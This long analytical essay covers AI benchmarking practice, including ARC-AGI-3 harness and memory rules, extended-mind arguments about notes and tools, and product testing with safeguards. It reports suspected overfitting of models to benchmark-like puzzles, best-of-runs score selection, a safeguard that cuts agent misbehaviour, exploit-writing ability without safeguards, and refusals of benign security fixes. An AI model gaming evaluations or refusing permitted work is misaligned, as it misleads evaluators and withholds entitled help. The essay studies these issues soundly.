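ARC Prize concludes from this that a future AGI won't need task-specific help either. The conclusion follows fairly directly from the organisation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If an engineer has to prepare a system for each new kind of game, and people need no such preparation, the system doesn't meet the definition. This reasoning applies to task-specific help, but not to memory that the system would use for any task.

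### Fairness without a theory of intelligence

Someone who thinks Chollet is wrong about intelligence might still want a *locked harness*, in which every model takes the test through the same software. Write $f(m,h)$ for the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Suppose two companies test models $A$ and $B$ in their own harnesses, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and let $h_0$ be a shared one. The gap between their published scores is

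$$f(A,h_A)-f(B,h_B)=\big[f(A,h_0)-f(B,h_0)\big]+\big[f(A,h_A)-f(A,h_0)\big]-\big[f(B,h_B)-f(B,h_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gap in the shared harness. The other two are what each model gains from its company's own harness. With a locked harness, only the first bracket remains, so a company can't improve its position by assigning more engineers to its harness. Outsiders can also rerun the test without negotiating over what counts as a legitimate setup. (Random variation between runs affects both designs.)

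This is a good argument for using the same harness, but that harness needn't be plain. A tester could give every model the same code sandbox and the same large memory. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a simple design because it makes comparisons fairer and a model's shortcomings easier to see. This reasoning has some merit. In a sandbox, brute-force search can hide a model's weak planning, and each extra feature adds design decisions that could favour one company's model.

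Leaving a feature out can favour a model too. Suppose model $A$ would score 50% in a plain harness and 55% in one with memory, while $B$ would score 40% and 80%. A locked plain harness puts $A$ ahead by 10 points, and a locked memory harness puts $B$ ahead by 25. Both tests treat the models identically, and each correctly shows which model does better in that harness, but neither supports a general ranking.

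### Which models a plain harness suits

The minimal interface also involves design choices. ARC Prize calls the program a harness in its documentation, and its designers had to decide how to display the game, which replies to accept and what to carry forward. OpenAI objects mainly to the last choice, arguing that discarding private reasoning hurts models trained to keep it more than models that put their working in the visible reply. OpenAI also says it previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages, though it doesn't name the benchmark.

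The comparison with a visitor to a test centre is also weakest on memory. ARC Prize's testing policy promises to use the same procedure for people and AI systems, so that nobody benefits from additional information or strategy. But a person remembers the thoughts that led to the last move, so giving both test-takers the same visible record of the game does not treat them equally.

ARC Prize answers, reasonably, that the Standard harness provides all the information required to solve each game. The system prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a capable model could work out that it should write down whatever it would need later. Coping with an unfamiliar memory limit is also a kind of adaptation, and Astra's shorthand notes suggest that models can learn to do it.

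But the score then depends on two abilities, learning the game and learning to work without earlier reasoning, and a low score doesn't show which one the model struggled with. Sol's score nearly tripled after OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory, so the memory limit probably caused much of its apparent weakness at learning games. A high score in a minimal harness is stronger evidence than a low one, because it is hard to attribute to outside help, while a low score could have several causes, some of which would never arise in ordinary use.

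The text format of the games raises a similar worry, since a model might reason well but read a grid of numbers badly. ARC Prize answers that reading can't be the limiting factor, because the same frontier model solved a game it had otherwise failed when given the right hand-written harness. This shows that the model could get what it needed from the grid. But the harness also let the model search its past moves with Python code, so the result fits OpenAI's complaint about memory just as well.

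### What a ban on harnesses leaves in

A minimal harness keeps developers from preparing for a test through the harness, but they can still prepare the model through training. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with no agent harness, yet the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that frontier models had become overfitted to both, whether by accident or on purpose. In one simple method the paper describes, a developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model has seen so many similar puzzles that it hardly needs to adapt to a new one.

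Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The model set a record of 30.2%, when Anthropic's Fable-class models had reached about 20%. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better reasoning. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and Witness scores can't show what was in the training data, so the evidence supports only a suspicion.

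ARC Prize relies on new games to deal with this problem. It made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, and it used a test in the spirit of Chollet's formula to check whether the games were unlike one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. New games help a good deal against memorised solutions, but they can't remove a model's general familiarity with small grid games, and the locked harness doesn't affect it.

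A ban on tools can also miss hidden ones. ARC Prize allows no tools by default and is especially strict about web search, because a search could leak semi-private games. But the ban covers only the settings that the tester controls. A provider could still run a code interpreter on its own servers and return only the final reply.

If a provider did this, it would weaken the fairness argument more than the argument from developer-aware generalisation. Two models would appear to take the same test while getting different amounts of help, which a locked harness is supposed to prevent. But a general code interpreter contains no preparation for ARC-AGI-3, so Chollet's standard gives no reason to object to it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that ARC Prize will test systems "served behind a general-purpose API", which seems to allow whatever a provider offers all its customers.

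This made the original treatment of memory hard to defend. Under the March rules, a model could have used a hidden tool behind the API without anyone being able to detect it, while a documented memory feature of the same API went unused.

### The change of September 2026

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it announced that it would report clearly labeled scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It said the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context-management features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize describes results from runs with a code sandbox as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and still doesn't treat them as comparable to its human tests.

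The new rules fit Chollet's theory better than the old ones did, though the change could look like a retreat under pressure from OpenAI. A feature that keeps old reasoning contains no part of the solution to any game, so it adds almost nothing to the priors in his formula. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize argued in July that official scores should exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Standard harness still serves that separate purpose.

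ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Its earlier argument doesn't establish this, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier thoughts as they played. A system could learn every game as efficiently as they did and still do badly if the harness erased its reasoning after each move. Failure in the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence against AGI, unless there is another reason to think general intelligence requires coping with that restriction.

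### When ideas from harnesses move into models

ARC Prize has another reason not to worry about leaving harnesses out of the official test: it expects their best general ideas to end up inside models, where the test will eventually capture them. Its main example is the path from chain-of-thought prompting to o1. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on reasoning problems if the prompt contained worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, OpenAI developed the idea in internal projects called Q* and then Strawberry before it released o1. ARC Prize credits reasoning of this kind with the first signs of fluid intelligence in systems based on language models.

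So the same general technique was outside help in 2022 and part of the model's intelligence two years later. Chollet's argument can explain the difference by how much of the work a human had to do for each kind of task, not by where the technique was located. The early prompts needed a person to write suitable worked examples, while o1 produced its own reasoning for problems that nobody had prepared it for.

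Testing through an API doesn't show whether an improvement came from the model's weights or from the software around them. The paper describes ideas flowing "behind the model API layer", which can happen in two ways. Developers can train a model to do what the harness used to do, as they did with o1, which changes the weights. Or they can move the harness software onto their own servers and leave the weights alone. If a company built compaction into every call and sold the package under a model's name, its score in the Standard harness could rise sharply although the network had learned nothing, and ARC Prize couldn't distinguish this from a better model.

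The expectation of migration also depends on providers choosing general ideas. ARC Prize encourages this by testing only commercial APIs with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that a company with many customers would hurt its business by tuning its model to one benchmark. The theory is plausible for features that would make the product worse at other things, but less convincing for extra training on puzzle games, which might not make the product worse for customers and would help the company at its next launch.

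Migration also makes scores harder to compare over time. The Standard harness can stay the same for years while providers move more and more software behind their APIs. A rising score would then reflect a mix of better networks, better training in how to take notes, and programs that earlier testers would have counted as part of the harness. Only the providers could know how much each contributed.

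## Whether memory and tools outside the model count as its own ability

Both of ARC Prize's harnesses use software outside the network to store information and return it to the model. Some researchers would not credit the model for this help. They want to test it with outside memory and tools switched off, much as psychologists test people without a notebook. Some philosophers, however, think a notebook can be part of a person's mind, and their argument might extend to a model's notes. The choice between these views can change a model's score on one well-known measure of general intelligence by up to 16 points out of 100.

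### Ten abilities tested without outside help

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a detailed version of the unaided view. They define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and they test for it by measuring ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

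Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points each for maths and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for processing sound. It earned 4 points each for working memory, visual processing and retrieving long-term memories, 3 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

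In the storage tests, a tester gives the AI a phone number, teaches it an invented cipher or introduces fictional people, then asks about them after "48 hours' worth of experiences". The tester must ask in a new session, when the answer is no longer in the context window, and must disable external tools. A model with fixed weights can't pass under these rules because it keeps nothing from the first session. A tester could therefore have predicted GPT-5's score of zero from its design.

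The prediction could fail if a product's memory feature counts as part of the AI. One storage test checks whether the AI still follows a user's preference for the Oxford comma a week later, and memory features are designed to retain such preferences. The ban on external tools gives internet search as its example but leaves unclear whether a saved list of preferences is also a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT selects how much reasoning to use for each question, so they weren't testing the model alone.

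They also allow memory to sit outside the original network, suggesting that an AI could store memories in a module that keeps adjusting its weights, such as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a trained model). So an added part can count if it changes how the network computes, but apparently not if it is a text file that the network reads.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues distrust outside help because of what they call *capability contortions*, in which an AI uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. One contortion is to use a long context window in place of lasting memory. A programmer can put a whole codebase into the context, for example, and the model then seems to know the project. But long contexts are inefficient and expensive, they can overload the model's attention, and they break down on work that builds up over days or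 weeks. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, compare the model's condition to amnesia, since each new session starts from nothing. (Khoja is also an author of the definition.)

Another contortion is using search in place of reliable recall. An AI earns the definition's 4 points for accurate recall only if, without searching, it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. With a search engine it could presumably look up many of the answers, but the test would no longer measure how often it fails to notice that it doesn't know something.

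Poor recall can cause mistakes even when a search engine is available, because a model has to detect gaps in its knowledge to decide when to search. This is a good reason to keep at least one test without search.

The argument about lasting memory is weaker. If notes and long contexts break down over weeks, the storage tests would show this with notes allowed, so a ban would be unnecessary. The ban changes the score only when the workaround succeeds, and a workaround that succeeds on varied tests is hard to call brittle. Allowing notes would also show which tests they help with most, since a text file probably helps with some more than others. It can hold a phone number or a limerick exactly, but it can't capture much of a stranger's voice, which another test requires the AI to match to a name.

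Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that people who mistake contortions for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. This is a fair point for forecasters, who need to know which problems developers still have to solve. But it doesn't show that an agent with working notes has no memory.

### How many points depend on the boundary

If outside memory and search worked perfectly and GPT-5 got full credit for them, it would gain 10 points for storage and 6 for retrieval, raising its score from 57% to 73%. This is a calculated upper limit for the two memory abilities, not a test result. A more realistic limit is 71%, because two of the six retrieval points are for fluency, and search would hardly help with fluency tasks such as drawing as many designs as possible in a minute.

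The size of the change also depends on how the theory divides memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that older versions of the theory treat storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the remaining nine abilities equally, about 9 points instead of 16 would depend on the boundary.

A plain average may also understate how much memory matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He uses a family of averages instead. For ten ability scores $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$, each from 0 to 100, it is

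$$M_p=\left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+\dots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati averages $M_p$ over $p$ from $-1$ to $1$ and gets 24% for GPT-5. The ordinary average of the same scores, which come from an earlier version of the definition, is 58%.

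A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He also simulates a model like GPT-5 with a storage score of 30% instead of 0%, and finds a large improvement. With the published scores, raising storage to 30% lifts the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%. On a measure like this, the decision whether to count a notes file could affect the score more than everything else the model does.

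It isn't clear that general intelligence works this way, though. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10% to 18%. But the 24% figure and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, since an AI with a total of 90% and no storage would still be badly impaired. Publishing all ten also lets readers decide for themselves whether outside memory counts.

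There don't seem to be any scores for newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, takes its scores from the same table. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, a 50% chance that an AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, but he gave no scores for them. So these scores show how much the boundary can matter, but not how close current models are to AGI.

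### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting outside memory comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

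The argument relies on the *parity principle*: if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. Wheeler treats this principle as central to Clark's later defence of extended minds. It rules out location as a reason to exclude a process, but we still need another way to decide which processes are thinking. Someone who is already sure that looking things up isn't remembering could accept the principle and conclude that a notebook implanted in Otto's brain wouldn't be memory either.

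Clark and Chalmers count only some notebooks as part of a person's mind. Otto's qualifies because it is constantly available, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what it says without checking. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, but leave this open.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in "The Extended Mind." One is that a device can be part of someone's thinking, like a calculator that a person always carries and regularly uses. The other is that a belief can be stored outside the brain, as in Otto's notebook. The distinction is useful for AI because a code interpreter processes information, while a notes file stores it.

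### The conditions applied to AI systems

Otto's three conditions give different answers for four common kinds of outside help.

| | Always available? | Easy to consult? | Trusted without checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends | Yes, it is the input to every call | Mostly |
| Notes file | If the harness keeps it between sessions | Yes, if the harness loads it automatically | Reasonable if only the model writes in it |
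| Search engine | If the product includes one | The model must write a query and read the results | Risky |
| Code interpreter | If the product includes one | The model must write a program | Often, though programs have bugs |

The context window meets the conditions best during a session, since the model doesn't have to look anything up. But the context disappears when the session ends, so it resembles working memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues classify it that way.

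Whether a notes file counts as lasting memory depends on the harness. If a product loads the same notes every time the model runs, the file is much like Otto's notebook, but if a tester attaches it for one benchmark and then removes it, it is more like a notebook Otto borrows for an exam. Two companies could therefore run identical weights and only one of their agents would have lasting memory. This result is sensible, but it makes memory a property of the agent rather than the model.

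The source of the notes matters too. Otto wrote his notebook from his own experience, but Gemini 3.7 Flash played the public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.6's manuals. Even if those manuals were constantly available, easy to consult and fully trusted, the knowledge in them would still come from GPT-5.6's experience. A test of learning therefore seems to need some form of Clark and Chalmers's optional condition. Testers would have to drop the word "consciously" from it, but they can at least check whether the agent worked out the information for itself.

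Search engines have the weakest claim to count as part of an AI's own ability. Strangers write the pages, and some are wrong or deliberately misleading, so a model that trusted them automatically would be a bad researcher. An agent that searches well is skilled at finding and judging information, which is different from remembering it.

Otto's conditions don't fit a code interpreter well because it doesn't hold beliefs, so Gertler's calculator is a closer comparison. If a model multiplied two large numbers step by step in its private reasoning, nobody would object to counting the answer. Under the parity principle, we should also count the answer if the model writes a short program and has the interpreter run the steps. The case is harder when the program does something the model couldn't do at all on its own.

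### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think Clark and Chalmers show that the notebook is closely connected, or coupled, to Otto's mind, and then wrongly conclude that it is part of his mind. They joke that by this reasoning a pencil could think that two plus two is four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

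Clark has replied that he never meant coupling alone to be enough. In his view, the notebook counts because of how the information in it guides Otto's actions, and the close connection just makes this possible.

The claim about meaning is hard to apply to AI. To exclude a notes file but include the network, we would have to show that the numbers inside the network have meaning of their own, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. If those numbers have no meaning of their own, the same objection excludes the network too.

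Adams and Aizawa are right that connecting a model to a tool doesn't give the model the tool's ability. A language model connected to a chess engine can beat any human player, but those wins are almost no evidence of whether the model itself can play chess. We can say the combined system plays well without attributing that ability to the model.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, raises a similar question about parts and wholes. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and copy out replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding.

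According to the *systems reply*, the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply think his brain would then be running a second mind that does understand Chinese.

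Benchmarks don't settle this dispute about understanding because they measure performance. Whichever side is right, the man can answer questions in Chinese with the rulebook and can't without it. A tester should remove the rulebook to find out what the man knows and leave it in place to find out what the room can do.

Searle's answer is a problem for anyone who counts only what is inside the network as the model's own ability, because it implies that moving the rulebook into the man's head changes nothing important. By the same reasoning, a model wouldn't understand its notes any better if an engineer trained it on them using a LoRA adapter. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept the adapter as memory and reject the notes, so they need a reason other than understanding. They could argue that knowledge in the weights is faster to use, or that a network can combine it more flexibly with other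 knowledge. A tester could check both claims by comparing a copy of the model that has the notes with a copy that has the adapter.

### Equal conditions for people and models

People who want to exclude tools often appeal to fairness. ARC Prize, for example, separates Astra's code-sandbox runs from its other results because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This is reasonable, but if equal conditions required identical equipment, the Standard harness would fail too, because it lets the model keep written notes, which are a kind of scratch pad.

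The better defence of the notes is that they substitute for the memory the participants already had. A person can remember the last fifty moves without a scratch pad, but a model without notes or history can't. Giving the model some memory therefore makes the conditions more equal, even though the equipment is different.

It is hard, however, to give the model the right amount of memory. A model with dozens of earlier grids in its context has an exact copy of each one, which no ordinary person could match from memory. If the harness keeps the grids but discards the model's reasoning, the model has a better record of the screen than a person would, but a worse record of its own thoughts.

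Psychological tests don't provide an answer either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, treats it as an open question whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable for people and machines, and argues that validating the tests on people can't settle it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests, which predict how well people do on other mental tests, may not do the same for AI. Testing a model without tools has the same weakness. People take their memories with them when they leave a memory test, so their scores are some evidence of how well they will remember things elsewhere, but a model's score of zero for storage is little evidence of how it will perform in a product that gives it notes.

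The definition also makes an exception for pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to draw a complicated mental image, but they still include image and video generation in the test. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 3 points for it. If a chatbot passes these requests to a separate image model, its score already includes points that mostly reflect that tool's ability.

Which conditions count as equal depends on the comparison. To compare a model's mind with a person's, a tester should give the model the faculties that participants bring with them, such as memory of what they have just seen and thought, and leave out search engines and code. People use search engines and code at work, so a comparison with workers should allow both. That comparison would also need a new human baseline, because a person who can write code might solve an ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer moves. Neither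 comparison works if only the model or only the people have tools.

### A tool that does the skilled part

A notes file stores what the model has learned, and a code interpreter runs what it has written, but some tools add a skill of their own. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, measured the effect of one such tool on GPT-6 Astra in a robot simulation. The robot had two arms and a mobile base, and its 26 household, shop and factory tasks included loading a dishwasher and putting a peg in a hole.

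In one setup, Astra controlled the robot directly, using camera images and one annotated demonstration of each task to choose where to move the arms, grippers and base. In the other, it could also hand control to a *policy*, a separate network that turns camera images into robot movements. Yao and colleagues tried two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and InternW0-Δ, which their developers had trained on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. Astra decided when a policy should take over and for how long, up to 300 simulation steps at a time.

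| Setup | Success rate | Steps run by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 46.7% | none |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | 41.4% | all |
| Astra with $\pi_{0.5}$ | 53.0% | 66.9% |
| InternW0-Δ alone | 49.2% | all |
| Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% | 65.4% |

Each combination did better than either of its parts, but the policy carried out about two thirds of the steps. This doesn't mean it accounted for two thirds of the success, because one well-timed decision can matter more than many routine movements. The individual tasks show more clearly what each part contributed.

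On the dishwasher task, Astra succeeded 5% of the time alone and 60% with the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, but $\pi_{0.5}$ alone succeeded 65% of the time. The improvement evidently came from the policy's skill, and Astra may even have hurt performance. On another task, folding a pair of glasses and closing them in a case, Astra alone succeeded 20% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ alone 65%, but together they succeeded 85% of the time. The policy did the folding and closed the lid, but the pair was more reliable than the policy alone, so Astra probably contributed too.

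The policies easily meet Otto's conditions. They were available throughout each run, Astra could call them in one step, and it let them work unsupervised for up to 300 steps. But this doesn't mean Astra can fold glasses, because Otto wrote his own notebook, while the policies learned from 6,600 demonstrations that Astra had no part in. Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation also excludes this sort of preparation, so the higher scores are poor evidence of general capability, even for the combined system.

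Astra did better than the policies on a sequence that wasn't in their training data. In a small extra experiment, Yao and colleagues asked for a bookmark to be put on an open book, then a pen on the same book. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts without a policy or a demonstration. The two policies tested, $\pi_{0.5}$ and a stronger one called OpenWAM-α, failed every time, either stopping after the bookmark or moving the pen out of order.

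Part of Astra's job was to manage the policy when it had one, and it did this unevenly. If each task had gone entirely to either Astra or the policy, whichever had the higher success rate alone, the average would have been about 56% with $\pi_{0.5}$ and 61% with InternW0-Δ, though choosing with hindsight makes these estimates a little too high. The combinations achieved 53% and 56%. Yao and colleagues found that Astra relied on the policies even for tasks they rarely completed. After taking back control, it often moved one arm without telling the other to keep hold of an object. In 17% to 19% of these cases, the arm holding the object lost its grip or Astra reported a disruption within the next two calls. The harness also gave Astra no way to assign a policy a smaller goal than the full task. On a long task called Shop, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of attempts alone and 5% with Astra in charge.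 Neither Astra nor $\pi_{0.5}$ completed Shop alone, but together they succeeded in three of twenty attempts.

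## The case for testing the system people use

A law firm that lets an AI agent work on its files wants to know whether the drafts are good, what they cost, and what the agent might do to the files. It has little reason to ask whether the agent's notes belong to the model or to the harness. Some testers therefore prefer to judge the deployed system, because it is what does the work and causes any harm. On this view, the firm can't learn much from a score for part of the system without a further argument that the score applies to the whole.

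Testing a model with its deployed safeguards can change the apparent risk a lot. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports failure rates on an internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 22.0% without Auto-review, a Codex safeguard that can block an agent's actions, and 4.3% with it. Astra's rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. Sol therefore failed about nine times as often as Astra without the safeguard, but only 2.4 times as often with it.

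OpenAI's objection to discarding private reasoning also supports testing the system people use. Its products keep that reasoning, so a test that discards it measures a different system from the one people use. In July 2026, after its experiment with Sol on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use its Responses API, retained reasoning and compaction. It said these settings "best match real-world use in ChatGPT and Codex".

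OpenAI's recommendation is narrower than testing the whole deployed system, because a test with those settings includes the product's memory but not necessarily its system prompt, tools or safeguards. OpenAI's own launch scores for Astra come from its research environment or its API, not from production ChatGPT, which OpenAI warns in the post may give slightly different output. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers two slightly different versions, one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the other in Codex and the API.

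People without a model to sell have made part of the same argument. In the newsletter article *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that an agent's score belongs to the whole evaluation system, including its prompt, tools, time limits and retry rules. But someone who accepts this could still prefer to test a locked harness. Supporters of product testing also have to show that products differ from the locked harness in ways that matter.

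There is some evidence that models perform better in their own developers' tools. On a mid-2026 leaderboard from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so only the gap for GPT-5.5 looks clearly larger than chance. GPT-5.5 could be better adapted to Codex, or Codex could just be the better harness, but people who use the model in Codex get the better performance in either case.

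OpenAI sells developers access to its model through the API, and it sells ChatGPT subscribers a system it has already assembled. TNW leaves out the second product when it objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 while "the thing on sale is a model". The setup that scored 99.9% is closer to what subscribers get than the one that scored 62.7%, but neither run tested ChatGPT.

### What the tester has to write down

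A product's name doesn't identify what someone tested. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which describes a ranking by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calls each public row "an agent variant, not a model". If a setting changes the agent's behaviour, that variant gets its own row. A report on a product needs at least this much detail, plus the version number and the date.

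A test of the whole system also has to list the tools and specify what the agent may do with them. On FrontierCode, one of the benchmarks in the index, agents can use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the published fix for the bug. On Terminal-Bench, an agent can download software packages and read manuals, but it can't fetch the reference solution. Without these rules, a product with web search could score well by looking up the answers.

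Limits on time or steps can also decide a result. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of questions about large codebases, raised its limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models. The higher limit seems fair to models that explore more, but older and newer models are now compared under different limits.

Products with the same accuracy can differ in cost and speed. The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) runs a coding test in which Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. Fable cost $75 for the full set and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, while Opus cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. Artificial Analysis also reports cost, tokens and time, but it bases cost on API prices, so its cost figures don't show what a subscriber pays.

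Testers can easily overlook the help a system gets from its user. In Codex, Astra can send the user a question while it continues with other work. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI's safety checks can also pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex so that the user can review an action, while in the API the task stops. An automated test with no user could therefore underrate the product, and a test with a helpful engineer would partly measure the engineer's skill.

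imec, a research institute, tries to copy working conditions closely. Its coding test gives each simulated developer a separate harness, with its own environment, resources and web access. This makes the test more realistic for programmers, but every added detail is another thing to fix and report.

### A product can change while its weights stay the same

At launch, OpenAI gave Astra in Codex a new kind of memory that lets it keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows, so it no longer depends on a single compressed summary. Users at first had to turn this on in a configuration file, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Two testers who ran "Astra in Codex" on default settings, one before the default changed and one after, would have tested different memory systems under the same name.

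OpenAI announced that change, but others are discovered only if a tester keeps checking. Artificial Analysis warned in *编程智能体基准测试*, the Chinese edition of its coding agent results, that one endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model) had filtered more content since the test. The published score still correctly recorded the test, but a new customer might not get the same performance.

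Other people can check a dated result if it comes with full logs, but they can repeat the test only if the vendor keeps the old configuration running. Researchers can store open weights and harness code and rerun them years later, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Product scores therefore need regular retesting, and a claim that a product has some ability should include the test date.

### Safeguards and refusals

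OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The public version refuses to create even a proof-of-concept exploit, so if the safeguards work, it should score close to zero on the same tasks.

Both scores would be valid. A company could learn from the low one what an ordinary subscriber can do with Astra. The high one is evidence of what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards, which is why safety testers look for a system's upper limit. A product test can seriously understate general capability because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do.

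The result also depends on who the customer is, so a tester has to say which kind of account the test used. OpenAI planned to give approved defenders less restrictive access to Astra through its Daybreak programme. In November 2026 it also limited a security model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Safeguards also affect work that isn't dangerous. In its August test, Ruby on Rails found that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix an open redirect, a common web security bug, apparently because of the wording of the bug report. Claude Fable 5 had earlier refused to do a security audit. Fable 5.1 does security work, so the restriction had more to do with that release than with what Claude models can do.

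In its launch post, OpenAI handled refusals by Anthropic's models in three ways. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable 5.1. On three biology and chemistry benchmarks, OpenAI left the Fable models out because they refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, another test of software attacks, OpenAI used results from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses all this in footnotes, and each choice is defensible alone. But as a result, one table includes a score produced by two models, some empty cells, and a score from a model that ordinary customers can't use.

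In its coding index, Artificial Analysis gives an attempt zero if a refusal ends it, but scores the attempt normally if the agent switches to another model and finishes. The firm reports how often attempts end in a block and says refusals can't have lowered the score by more than this rate. That limit seems too low, because when a weaker model takes over and fails, the refusal may also have prevented a success by the original model.

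Let $S$ be the published score, $B$ the percentage of attempts that refusals blocked, and $F$ the percentage that another model finished. The score $S^*$ that the original model would have achieved without refusals lies somewhere in

$$S-F\ \le\ S^*\ \le\ S+B+F.$$

The lower limit covers the case where the replacement succeeded every time and the original would have failed. If $B$ is 2 and $F$ is 5, refusals could have lowered the score by up to 7 points instead of 2.

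Even this rule departs from ordinary use, because when a provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis retries it until it completes, up to ten times. The score therefore overstates how well the system works for a customer who gives up after the first block.

### Vendors choose what to publish

OpenAI says its launch scores for Astra are the highest it achieved at any reasoning effort. This is a legitimate way to report what a model can do, but it favours lucky runs. Suppose a model is equally good at six effort levels, and is run once at each, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the six scores will be about 2.5 points above the true score. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 0.3 points on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark.

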